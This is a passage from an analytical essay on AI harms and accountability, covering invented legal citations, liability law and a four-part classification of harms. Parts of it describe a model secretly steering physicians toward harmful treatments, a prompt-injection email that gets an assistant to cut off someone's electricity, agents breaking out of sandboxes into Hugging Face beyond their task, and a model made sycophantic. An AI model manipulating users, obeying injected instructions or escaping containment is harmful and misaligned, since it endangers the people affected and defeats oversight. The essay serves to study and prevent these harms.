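5. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. There will therefore be more and more harms for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

The obvious remedy is to have a human expert verify each result. Matthias considers this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and points out that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. The benefits office has a milder form of this problem, since it can get experts, but using enough of them would cancel most of its savings.

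The main reply is that designers and deployers remain responsible because they chose to use a machine they knew would make mistakes. Matthias partly accepts this. He allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but not for a particular lift making an executive miss a meeting. He also argues that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility.

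This last step is the weakest in the argument. The manager of the benefits office can't say which claimants will get a wrong decision tomorrow, but she knows that about seven or eight will. People are often responsible for harm they could foresee only in general. A brewery that skips its safety tests is to blame for the customers it poisons, even though it couldn't have named them beforehand.

Language models fit the third step less well than adaptive lifts do. Most don't learn while people use them, so a provider can test the exact version it releases. Their typical mistakes are also well known. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented legal citations are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. If so, it would be much harder for a provider or a lawyer to claim that such errors were unexpected.

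The remaining gap is narrower. A model may still cause a kind of harm that no careful provider could have anticipated, though how often this happens is unclear. A more common problem is that several people each control a small part of the outcome. The provider can blame the deployer's instructions, the deployer can blame the model, and the reviewer can blame her workload. All three may be partly right, but the claimant still needs someone to correct the decision and pay for the damage.

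### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the blame often goes to whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and the people who made and run it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

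She observes that control in a complex automated system is spread among designers, managers, regulators and operators. Automation reduces the operators' share of control and often hides from them what the system is doing. But they are the ones present when it fails, and their last actions are easy to see, so press reports and official inquiries tend to focus on them and overlook the others.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A blocked filter caused the reactor to shut down, and a relief valve then opened and jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. Maintenance staff had left other valves closed two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator. They concluded that too much water was flowing and turned off the emergency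 pumps.

That was a mistake, and Elish does not deny it. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the filters and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Newspapers still reported human error as the main cause, and the presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

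The idea's weakness is that nearly anyone at the end of a chain can claim to be its crumple zone. Elish's concept describes how blame can land on the wrong person, but not how much the operator deserves. A fair test is whether the person had the time, information and authority to act differently. The reviewer with 2.4 minutes per claim didn't have the time, so it would be unfair to blame her for the mistakes she missed, unless she could have refused to sign but said nothing. If her manager gave her only 48 drafts a day and she still approved them unread, much more of the blame would be hers.

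### Lawyers who sign invented cases

Accountability is easiest to see in courts, because a lawyer has to sign each document and a judge can demand an explanation. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, signers certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, including names and reference numbers, and lawyers have cited them in filings since at least 2023.

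Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains the main public database of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where the use of AI was only alleged. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

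The number of new cases may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the latest counts may still grow as he finds more decisions. He largely credits better models and tools for the fall, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study that found no consistent fall in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, so the improvement may have come partly from lawyers who now check. Legal research products aren't a safe substitute for checking. In an evaluation cited in the same paper, commercial legal tools gave invented or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

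Penalties vary widely. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 158 listed a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000, and 116 had a professional sanction. The dollar amounts include both fines and awards of the other side's costs. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) found warnings in about 28% of worldwide entries and monetary penalties in about 19%. The largest penalties are far above the $3,000 median. *The AI Sanction Wave* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) describes one of roughly $110,000 in Oregon and a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court.

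| Case | What the lawyer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Flycatcher*, New York, February and October 2026 | Cited 14 non-existent cases among 60 in one brief, then more in later filings | Default judgment against his client, and $38,877.59 in costs for him to pay |
| *Mercante v. Tarzia*, New York, October 2026 | Cited one invented case found with an AI tool | The judge found a breach of Rule 11 but imposed no sanction |
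| Arleesha Wilson, Ohio, November 2026 | Cited four invented cases, misrepresented seven real ones and made false statements to a judge | Indefinite suspension from practice |

In the *Flycatcher* case, The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts that the lawyer had AI review his brief three times but never checked the citations himself. The judge objected to his repeated refusal to verify, not to his use of AI. She held that even if she believed his whole explanation, he would have broken the rule by citing cases he had not read.

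He had time, information and authority, so he was not a crumple zone. His client, who had no control, lost the case by default. Something similar can happen in criminal cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in the papers for a murder appeal.

A lawyer's honesty after the error makes a large difference to the penalty. In *Mercante*, the lawyer admitted using an AI tool without checking its results and withdrew the citation. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) explains that a Rule 11 sanction is discretionary and must go no further than needed to deter a repeat. Wilson, by contrast, had misled the judge about where her cases came from. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that she had also paid nothing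 towards more than $647,000 in judgments against her.

A Delaware case is closer to the benefits reviewer's situation. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over invented authorities but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge took his limited control into account but still held him responsible for signing the brief.

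People without a lawyer are in a worse position. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. In New York, the general duties that come with signing a court paper apply to them as well as to lawyers, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. They can be identified and punished, but many can't do the checking that their signature certifies.

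The judges who have to catch the errors also have more filings to check. Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes a Washington state judge who used to see one or two motions from a person without a lawyer and now may get ten in 20 minutes.

Some states want to specify what a lawyer's signature certifies. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch for their quotations and holdings as well as their citations. Texas's wider wording matters because the Ohio court also punished the misuse of real cases. Lawyers can check that a case exists in a minute or two, but they have to read it to know whether it supports their argument.

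### Reports that nobody had to defend

Consultancies and governments also publish invented references, but their readers can't summon anyone to explain them. KPMG withdrew an October 2025 report on AI agents after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others said its claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, said only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the cited source, according to the Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. GPTZero profits from such findings, but the complaints from the organisations named in the report support this one.

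PwC's Middle East business responded to similar findings about four reports by saying that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). The company was identifiable and could have changed the text, but it did not explain how the errors got there, and the article reports no consequence beyond embarrassment.

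Mistakes matter more when a government pays for the work. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a health report for a Canadian province, meant to help with a shortage of nurses and doctors, that cited several non-existent studies under the names of real researchers. In another case, Deloitte had to give the Australian government a refund for a report containing AI-generated content. A refund compensates the client but doesn't help researchers who are falsely named as authors.

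### Who answers in law

The EU's AI Act covers people who approve what a high-risk system decides. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

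The Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits as high-risk, so the 200 drafts would probably fall under these rules. The Act sets no minimum time per decision, but an office that gives its reviewer 2.4 minutes for a 10-minute check would struggle to argue that her oversight is effective. The office doesn't have to make that argument yet, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses such as this one to 2 December 2027. The same law postponed the duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules to 2 August 2028.

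European data protection law already limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when a German agency calculated a credit score, this was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to give someone a loan. An official's formal approval at the end of the process may therefore not exempt it from the rule.

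These rules concern how a decision is made, while compensation depends mostly on liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

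This partly answers Matthias, who deals with moral and legal responsibility together, because a manufacturer can owe compensation for a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a claimant who wrongly lost a month's benefits. Its preamble also excludes mere information from the definition of a product, and companies may well argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information.

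The clearest precedent for holding a chatbot's deployer responsible is a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which had misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800. By the same reasoning, the power company would be responsible for the wrong date that its assistant gave the daughter.

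American law on chatbot providers is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the companion service Character.AI heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, so the case won't produce a verdict on whether the design caused the death. The coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT raise many of the same questions.

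A settlement can compensate a family and push a company to change its product, but it rarely forces anyone to explain in public what went wrong, which is also part of accountability.

### The same loss across a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry about rubber-stamping to the economy, culture and government. It starts from the claim that these systems serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep those people reasonably content.

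As AI gets cheaper and better, organisations have a reason to replace people with it, and those that don't fall behind their competitors. Organisations that need people less have less reason to consider what people want. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect workers. People might keep their votes, their seats on boards and their authority to sign off decisions, but have little effect on what happens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, without any sudden advance in AI or any system that is hostile to people.

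The benefits office is an example of how the process could start. Its manager has good reasons to keep one reviewer, and so does the manager of every similar office. As a result, people largely stop making decisions about welfare, although no one decided that they should.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh because both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The objection is serious, since millions of people who lost their jobs or their say in government would probably strike, protest or vote for restrictions long before the process was complete, and any of these could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that such resistance works only while institutions still need the people who resist, so it is crucial whether people resist before that need ends.

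Ownership is another difficulty for the argument. A company with no employees still has shareholders, and the law can require it to answer to them and to the public. This might leave power with a small group of rich people, which would be a grave harm, but a different one from humanity as a whole losing control.

The way courts have handled invented citations gives some reason for optimism on a small scale. Judges noticed the problem within months of its first appearance, held lawyers responsible for the filings they signed, and raised the penalties when small ones didn't work. But courts had unusual advantages, since opposing lawyers have every reason to look for mistakes and the false cases were easy to expose. When a model drafts a welfare decision, no opposing lawyer checks it for the claimant, and a wrong refusal looks much like a correct one.

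## How to tell the four apart, tested on hard cases

A claimant who is wrongly refused benefits can't tell from the letter what went wrong. The benefits office may have chosen a model that nobody had tested on benefit claims, the model may have ignored a rule that its makers built in, or the reviewer may have signed the draft without reading it. All three could have happened in the same case.

| | Whose intent is involved | Does the system work as specified? | How fast harm appears | Who is hurt | Where to stop it |
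|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate deployment | Nobody intends harm, but someone chooses the job | Usually | From the first use, though it may go unnoticed for a long time | People whose needs or circumstances the tests left out | Before use, by testing the system on that job or dropping the idea |
| Tool uplift | A malicious actor's | Usually, unless a safety feature fails | Within minutes for a scam, after months for laboratory work | Mostly people who never used the model | At the provider, through refusals and monitoring, and at the target |
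| Malfunction | Nobody's | No | Suddenly, sometimes after a long period without trouble | Users, and outsiders if the system can act | In testing, through limits on what the system can do, and by withdrawal |
| Over-reliance | Nobody's | Most of the time, which is why people trust it | Slowly, as checking declines, and then all at once when a serious error gets through | People affected by the decision, and workers who lose a skill | In workloads, spot checks and practice without the system |

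The differences in the speed column explain a common mistake in assigning causes. On the day of a wrong disconnection, the model's error is new and easy to see, but the clerk has been signing lists unread for months. Investigators who look only at that day will find the malfunction and miss the over-reliance.

### Four questions

An investigator can work out which categories apply by asking four questions about an event:

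1. Did someone intend the harm? If so, it involved malicious use.
2. Did the system depart from its specification? If so, it malfunctioned.
3. Had anyone shown that the system was fit for this job? If not, the deployment was inappropriate.
4. Did the harm depend on people having stopped checking? If so, they relied on the system too much.

The question about intent applies to everyone who could influence the system, including outsiders who never had an account. Finding malicious intent doesn't show that the model provided uplift, because a fraudster who would have stolen the same money with an old template used the model maliciously but gained nothing from it.

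Evidence that a model was fit for its task has to come from before the harm, and a well-tested model can be a sensible choice even if it gets one case wrong.

Unsuitable deployment and over-reliance are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both cases someone accepts a wrong answer. The difference is whether that person could have checked it. The power company's clerk can open the customer's account, so signing without reading is over-reliance. The daughter who asked when her father's bill was due had no easy way to check the date. Her case is unsuitable deployment, because the company let customers rely on the assistant for dates it might get wrong.

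### Several labels for one event

These questions can have more than one answer, because each label applies to a link in a causal chain and most serious harms have several links. To decide whether a link mattered, an investigator can imagine repairing it, leaving everything else the same, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. If a proper check would have caught the wrong refusal, the reviewer helped cause it by signing without reading, even though the model made the original mistake.

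This method can fail when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose the model used the wrong income for a claimant and also applied an expired rule, and either mistake alone would have led to a refusal. If the investigator repairs only one, the claimant is still refused, so the method would find that neither mistake caused the refusal. The investigator has to repair both together to see that they did.

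The four labels are useful even though an event can get several, because many events get only one. For example, a fraudster who asks a model for a polite payment reminder and sends it to strangers has used the model maliciously. The other three labels don't apply, because the model wrote a good reminder, the job was well within its abilities, and nobody had a duty to check the reminder.

When an incident can have more than one label, the category totals can add up to more than the number of incidents. If 60 of 100 incidents involve an unsuitable deployment and 50 involve a malfunction, at least 10 involve both. A chart that gives each incident one label doesn't show this overlap, and the label may depend on which cause the investigator noticed first.

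### Doctors advised by a model with harmful instructions

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expertise protects doctors from a model that is trying to mislead them. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. They made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases, with help from a conversational model.

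Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions and didn't know about either. In one set, the researchers instructed the model to steer the physician towards options that experts had agreed were correct, and in the other, towards options they had agreed were harmful. The researchers then compared 2,485 decisions that the model had tried to influence.

| Result | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
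|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians in the study suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

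Some physicians seem to have resisted better than others. Each physician made about 11 targeted decisions, or five or six under each set of instructions if they were divided evenly. If every decision had carried an independent 49% risk, about 97% of the physicians would have made at least one harmful decision, but only 84% did. Some people may have been harder to steer, or some cases may have been easier to judge. It would be valuable to find out which, since experience doesn't appear to explain the difference.

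The experiment was reported in a preprint posted in October 2026, which had not yet been peer reviewed. The comparison was with a model that steered towards the right answer, so the results don't show how the physicians would have done alone. They would probably have decided correctly less than 83% of the time, so the harm compared with no AI may be smaller than it looks. The physicians were not treating real patients, and the study did not measure how often models in use have instructions like these.

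If someone did this in a hospital, the answer to the question about intent would be "yes", but the malicious actor would be whoever wrote the instructions, who could be a dishonest employee, an intruder or even the company that supplied the product. The user would be a well-meaning doctor, so watching the doctors' accounts for suspicious requests would reveal nothing.

Whether the model malfunctioned depends on whose specification counts. It followed its instructions, but it did not behave like the product the hospital thought it had bought. If its provider had also trained it to refuse to harm patients, then a safety feature failed. The deployment would also be unsuitable, because any tests the hospital had run would have been on the model without the harmful instructions.

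The over-reliance label fits least well. The physicians accepted far more of the model's advice than it deserved, which meets the definition. But they were right to trust the same model under its other instructions, and most couldn't tell the difference. Telling them to check more carefully is a weak remedy, because they did their checking in conversation with the model. Better safeguards would be strict control over who can change a model's instructions, and a second opinion from a person or system that doesn't have those instructions.

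The earlier Pakistani trial, in which researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to 44 doctors, is closer to a malfunction. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model. If the errors affected only those people, the overall average loss of 14 points means they lost about 20 points on average. A doctor who receives bad advice may be unable to tell whether a fault or an attack caused it, so wards need some of the same protections against both, though only an attack has a perpetrator to find.

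### Instructions hidden in a document

An attacker without access to a model's standing instructions may still change what it does by putting a hostile sentence in a document it reads. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model processes both its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell which to obey. The article *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* warns that it could lead a model to recommend unsafe treatments. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks it first among risks for applications built on language models, as Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Harms*.

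Suppose the power company lets its assistant read incoming email and draft changes to accounts. A man who wants to hurt his former partner sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the company cuts off her electricity. The chain could have a link of each kind:

| Link in the chain | Label | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The man hides an instruction to close her account in his email | Malicious use | Email security staff, if the message looked suspicious |
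| The assistant obeys, although its makers specified that it should treat emails only as information | Malfunction | The provider, or software that limits which changes the assistant can draft |
| The company had tested the assistant on billing questions but never on incoming mail | Inappropriate deployment | The company, before it connected the mailbox |
| A clerk signs the disconnection without opening the account, where the woman's own payments would have raised doubts | Over-reliance | The clerk, and the manager who sets her workload |

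Fixing any one of these links would probably have kept the electricity on. The man's next best method might be to phone the company and pretend to be her. If its phone staff ask good security questions, the assistant has given him considerable uplift.

The malfunction label is open to dispute. If the provider had warned in its documents that the assistant might obey text in an email, the assistant behaved in a known way, and most of the responsibility moves to the company that connected it to the mailbox. If the provider had promised that emails couldn't give the assistant orders, the provider keeps much more of the responsibility. The man's responsibility is the same in either case.

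### Three earlier cases

The same questions give mixed answers for cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Intended harm? | Departure from specification? | Shown fit for the job? | Dependent on people having stopped checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man who ate bromide after consulting ChatGPT | No | Unknown, because the doctors never saw the conversation | No | Unclear, since he may never have been able to judge the advice |
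| The Raine family's lawsuit over long conversations | Nobody alleges that anyone meant to harm him | Alleged, and OpenAI denies responsibility | Disputed | Probably not |
| The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Not by a person | Yes | No, as nobody had shown that the sandboxes would hold such agents | Partly, because staff let the test continue after warnings |

"Unknown" is a useful answer if it shows which evidence is missing, which in the bromide case is the chat record.

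The Hugging Face case shows a weakness in the question about intent. No person wanted the break-in, but many of the agents pursued it while noting that it was outside their task. Calling this a malfunction puts it in the same category as a chatbot's wrong answer about a tariff, although an agent that works around obstacles needs very different containment.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT database, handles this case better. It classifies risks by whether a person or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. An outcome counts as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, so the break-in would be an intentional harm by an AI system before deployment.

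Intent is also hard to classify under this scheme. The researchers collected 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications and coded each as its original source presented it. They coded 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the remaining 31% had no clearly specified intent. If published descriptions of general risks leave intent unclear nearly a third of the time, an investigator with one confusing incident will often have to do the same.

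### Harms that the four categories miss

The four categories handle some subjects badly, and other published divisions show where.

Bias is hard to classify. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas by mechanism. It traces stereotypes to models that accurately reflect the language in their training data, including its prejudices. In one test it cites, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. A model that does this may have learned what its training rewarded, so the bias is a malfunction only if the model's makers specified better behavior.

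If an employer uses such a model to rank job applicants without checking for bias, the deployment is unsuitable, and the questions work well enough. They work badly when there is no decision to examine. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy stories in which the villains are always male. No single story is a problem, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them, so a test that starts from one event can't find it.

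Privacy cases are harder still, because a correct answer can cause the harm. A model might correctly infer from someone's public messages that she is ill, and better accuracy would make this harm worse. If a stalker asks for the inference, the category is malicious use, but if an ordinary product offers it unprompted to her colleague, the four questions may not reveal a problem. Weidinger and colleagues list such inferences as a separate risk, alongside the leaking of private information from training data.

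Other harms happen before anyone uses the model. Companies pay people to label data and rate answers, and some of them have to read violent or hateful text. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 450,000 such workers with median pay of $2.10 an hour, a figure best treated as approximate. Training also harms the environment before the model is used. In the MIT database, 13% of risks arise before deployment. The four categories cover only systems that someone is using or testing, so they leave out harm to the workers who helped build them.

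About 30% of the risks in the MIT database concern unfair discrimination (6%), privacy (5%) or socioeconomic and environmental harm (19%), none of which has its own category among the four. These are shares of the risks researchers have listed, so they don't measure how much harm each type does. They still suggest that a government using only the four categories to plan its AI policy would overlook a great deal.

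Concentration of power is one of the socioeconomic risks, and 41% of the classifications that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mention it. A few companies could gain too much control over an economy through products that work well, that customers want and that staff check carefully. Bengio and colleagues put broad effects, such as those on jobs and human autonomy, under systemic risks. The 2026 edition of their international report, written by more than 100 experts, leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Readers therefore need other reports for those topics.

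### Harm with no single cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticise the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both labels tend to direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused the system or the system behaved unexpectedly, and so to remedies for that step, such as punishing the culprit or improving the engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology.

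The main example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, for which the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

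The four questions partly explain this case. The car was unsuitable for a public road without its brake, and Uber's reliance on a driver to catch the car's mistakes was a poor substitute. But the questions don't cover why the engineers made that choice. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, structural risks are those that would remain much the same if one person behaved differently. A more cautious engineer at Uber would have faced the same competitors and the same worried executives.

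In some cases the four questions identify no cause. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks to whole societies, gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. If nobody intended the crash, each program followed its rules, each company had tested its own program, and staff were watching, the answers would clear everyone despite the harm.

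*TASRA* covers this case because it classifies risks by asking about accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. Harm without a responsible party gets its own type, called diffusion of responsibility. The questions form a decision tree that covers every case, at least for harms to society. This is an advantage over the four categories, but a complete classification is worth little unless it also reveals risks or suggests what to do about them. *TASRA* points out that sorting risks by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be complete.

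The best choice therefore depends on the task. A hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot would get more practical help from the four questions, while a government looking for neglected risks should start with the MIT database. A regulator who worries about how systems from many companies will interact needs *TASRA* or a structural analysis, because no single hospital or vendor can see that problem.

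### Does "accident" hide negligence?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) criticizes the usual labels more sharply. "X-risk" means the risk of an existential catastrophe, here including human extinction. Krueger argues that calling such a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses the people who built the system, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted it to happen. He thinks it would more likely come from people who don't want a disaster but accept some risk of one because they expect a large personal benefit. That is negligence or recklessness, and competition encourages it.

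Most of the objections in the comments on his post are about the word "accident". John Wentworth said the word suggests to him a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the US government's inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned a lot of blame. On the other side, Olivier Coutu noted that road safety specialists are abandoning the word because it implies that nobody is at fault.

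People plainly understand the word "accident" differently, so arguing over it can't achieve much. Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed that they don't cover everything. If two countries each used powerful AI to try to win a war and everyone died, he would call it neither an accident nor misuse.

Two replies to Krueger are harder to answer. Byrnes argued that newcomers need a way to distinguish an AI that kills people against its operators' wishes from one that kills people because its operators wanted it to, since many assume that only the second is realistic. Krueger prefers to spell out the details each time, which is reasonable in a long paper but much less practical in a headline or a law. Rohin Shah argued that "structural" may excuse people more than "accident" does. The public blamed Boeing for the 737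 MAX crashes, while a problem "in the structure" sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that blaming developers leads people to think that more careful developers would be enough, when incentives would keep pushing them to take risks.

Rob Bensinger raised a problem with "recklessness", the obvious alternative name for the category. A researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning is about someone else. The name would also turn a question about whether a system is safe into an argument about its makers' state of mind.

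Part of Krueger's criticism doesn't apply to the four categories. None is called "accident", and inappropriate deployment directly covers many cases of negligence, because it depends on what evidence somebody had before putting a system to work. A company can't defend itself by saying it meant well. Because the test is about evidence rather than feelings, it also avoids Bensinger's problem.

Calling a harm a malfunction can hide people's decisions, because the label directs attention to the machine. The flattering GPT-4o update was a malfunction, but OpenAI had released it despite doubts from its expert testers. Calling a harm over-reliance can put the blame on a clerk for a workload that her manager chose, which is how a moral crumple zone begins.

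A fifth question would fix much of this: did the people who controlled each link in the chain know about the risk, or should they have known? Criminal law already grades fault in roughly this way, by whether a person intended a harm, knew it would follow, ignored a serious risk of it, or failed to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. *TASRA* covers part of this range with a type called wilful indifference, illustrated by a fictional company whose employees complain that a profitable system may be harming users but never find a convenient time to change it.

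Negligence can occur at any link, so it is better to ask separately what people knew or could have learned than to make negligence a fifth category. Uber's engineers knew they had switched off the brake, the manager of the benefits office knows that most drafts go out unchecked, and the power company could easily have learned that its assistant reads hostile email. The evidence is often in internal messages and test results, though, so outsiders may need a court or a regulator to get it.

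Knowing who was negligent doesn't remove the pressure that made negligence attractive. If Uber had replaced its engineers, the next team would have had the same reasons to leave the brake off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to regulation and legal liability, which can change those reasons for every competitor at once. Governments have experience doing this within their own countries, though it is difficult. No authority can impose the same rules on all countries, so a government worried about a rival may accept a risk that it would forbid at home.

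## What changes when the weights are public

A government can order a company that does business in its country to change a closed model that runs on the company's own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies can run in any country, and neither the developer nor a regulator can be sure of reaching them all.

Publishing the weights doesn't create a new kind of harm, because the causes of all four kinds exist either way. The power company could give an untested job to a closed model or to one it had downloaded. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots got disappointing results from one closed model, GPT-4o, and two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Command R+. The group in the Chinese espionage case worked through Anthropic's closed service, while the German phishing test used open-weight models. Both kinds of model get their behaviour from training, so both can malfunction.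 A clerk who signs the disconnection list without reading it may not know which kind of model produced it.

Public weights change who can notice a problem and who can stop it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, then restored the previous version within days. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not take those copies back. Removing the model from the website would make it harder to find, but existing copies would keep working.

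### Deployment: a version the hospital can keep

The provider of a closed model can notice that a hospital is using a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, and can warn the hospital or cut off its access. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no record of such use, so the hospital has to find out for itself whether the model is suitable.

In return, the hospital gets more control. It can test the model on its own patients' records without sending them to another company, then keep using the exact version it tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls open-weight models "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". Outsiders can also test them more easily. The Australian researchers who questioned the ChatGPT Health results couldn't test that product because OpenAI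 didn't offer it in their country, which would not have stopped them from testing an open-weight model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that open-weight models can run without an internet connection, and that people can adapt them to languages and regions that large companies neglect. A remote clinic might otherwise have no model at all. But adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, which can have a drawback that is easy to miss.

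### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on thousands of ordinary medical questions and answers, and the model gets better at medicine. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that even harmless training like this can weaken a model's refusals, and Tse and colleagues list this effect among the accident risks of open weights.

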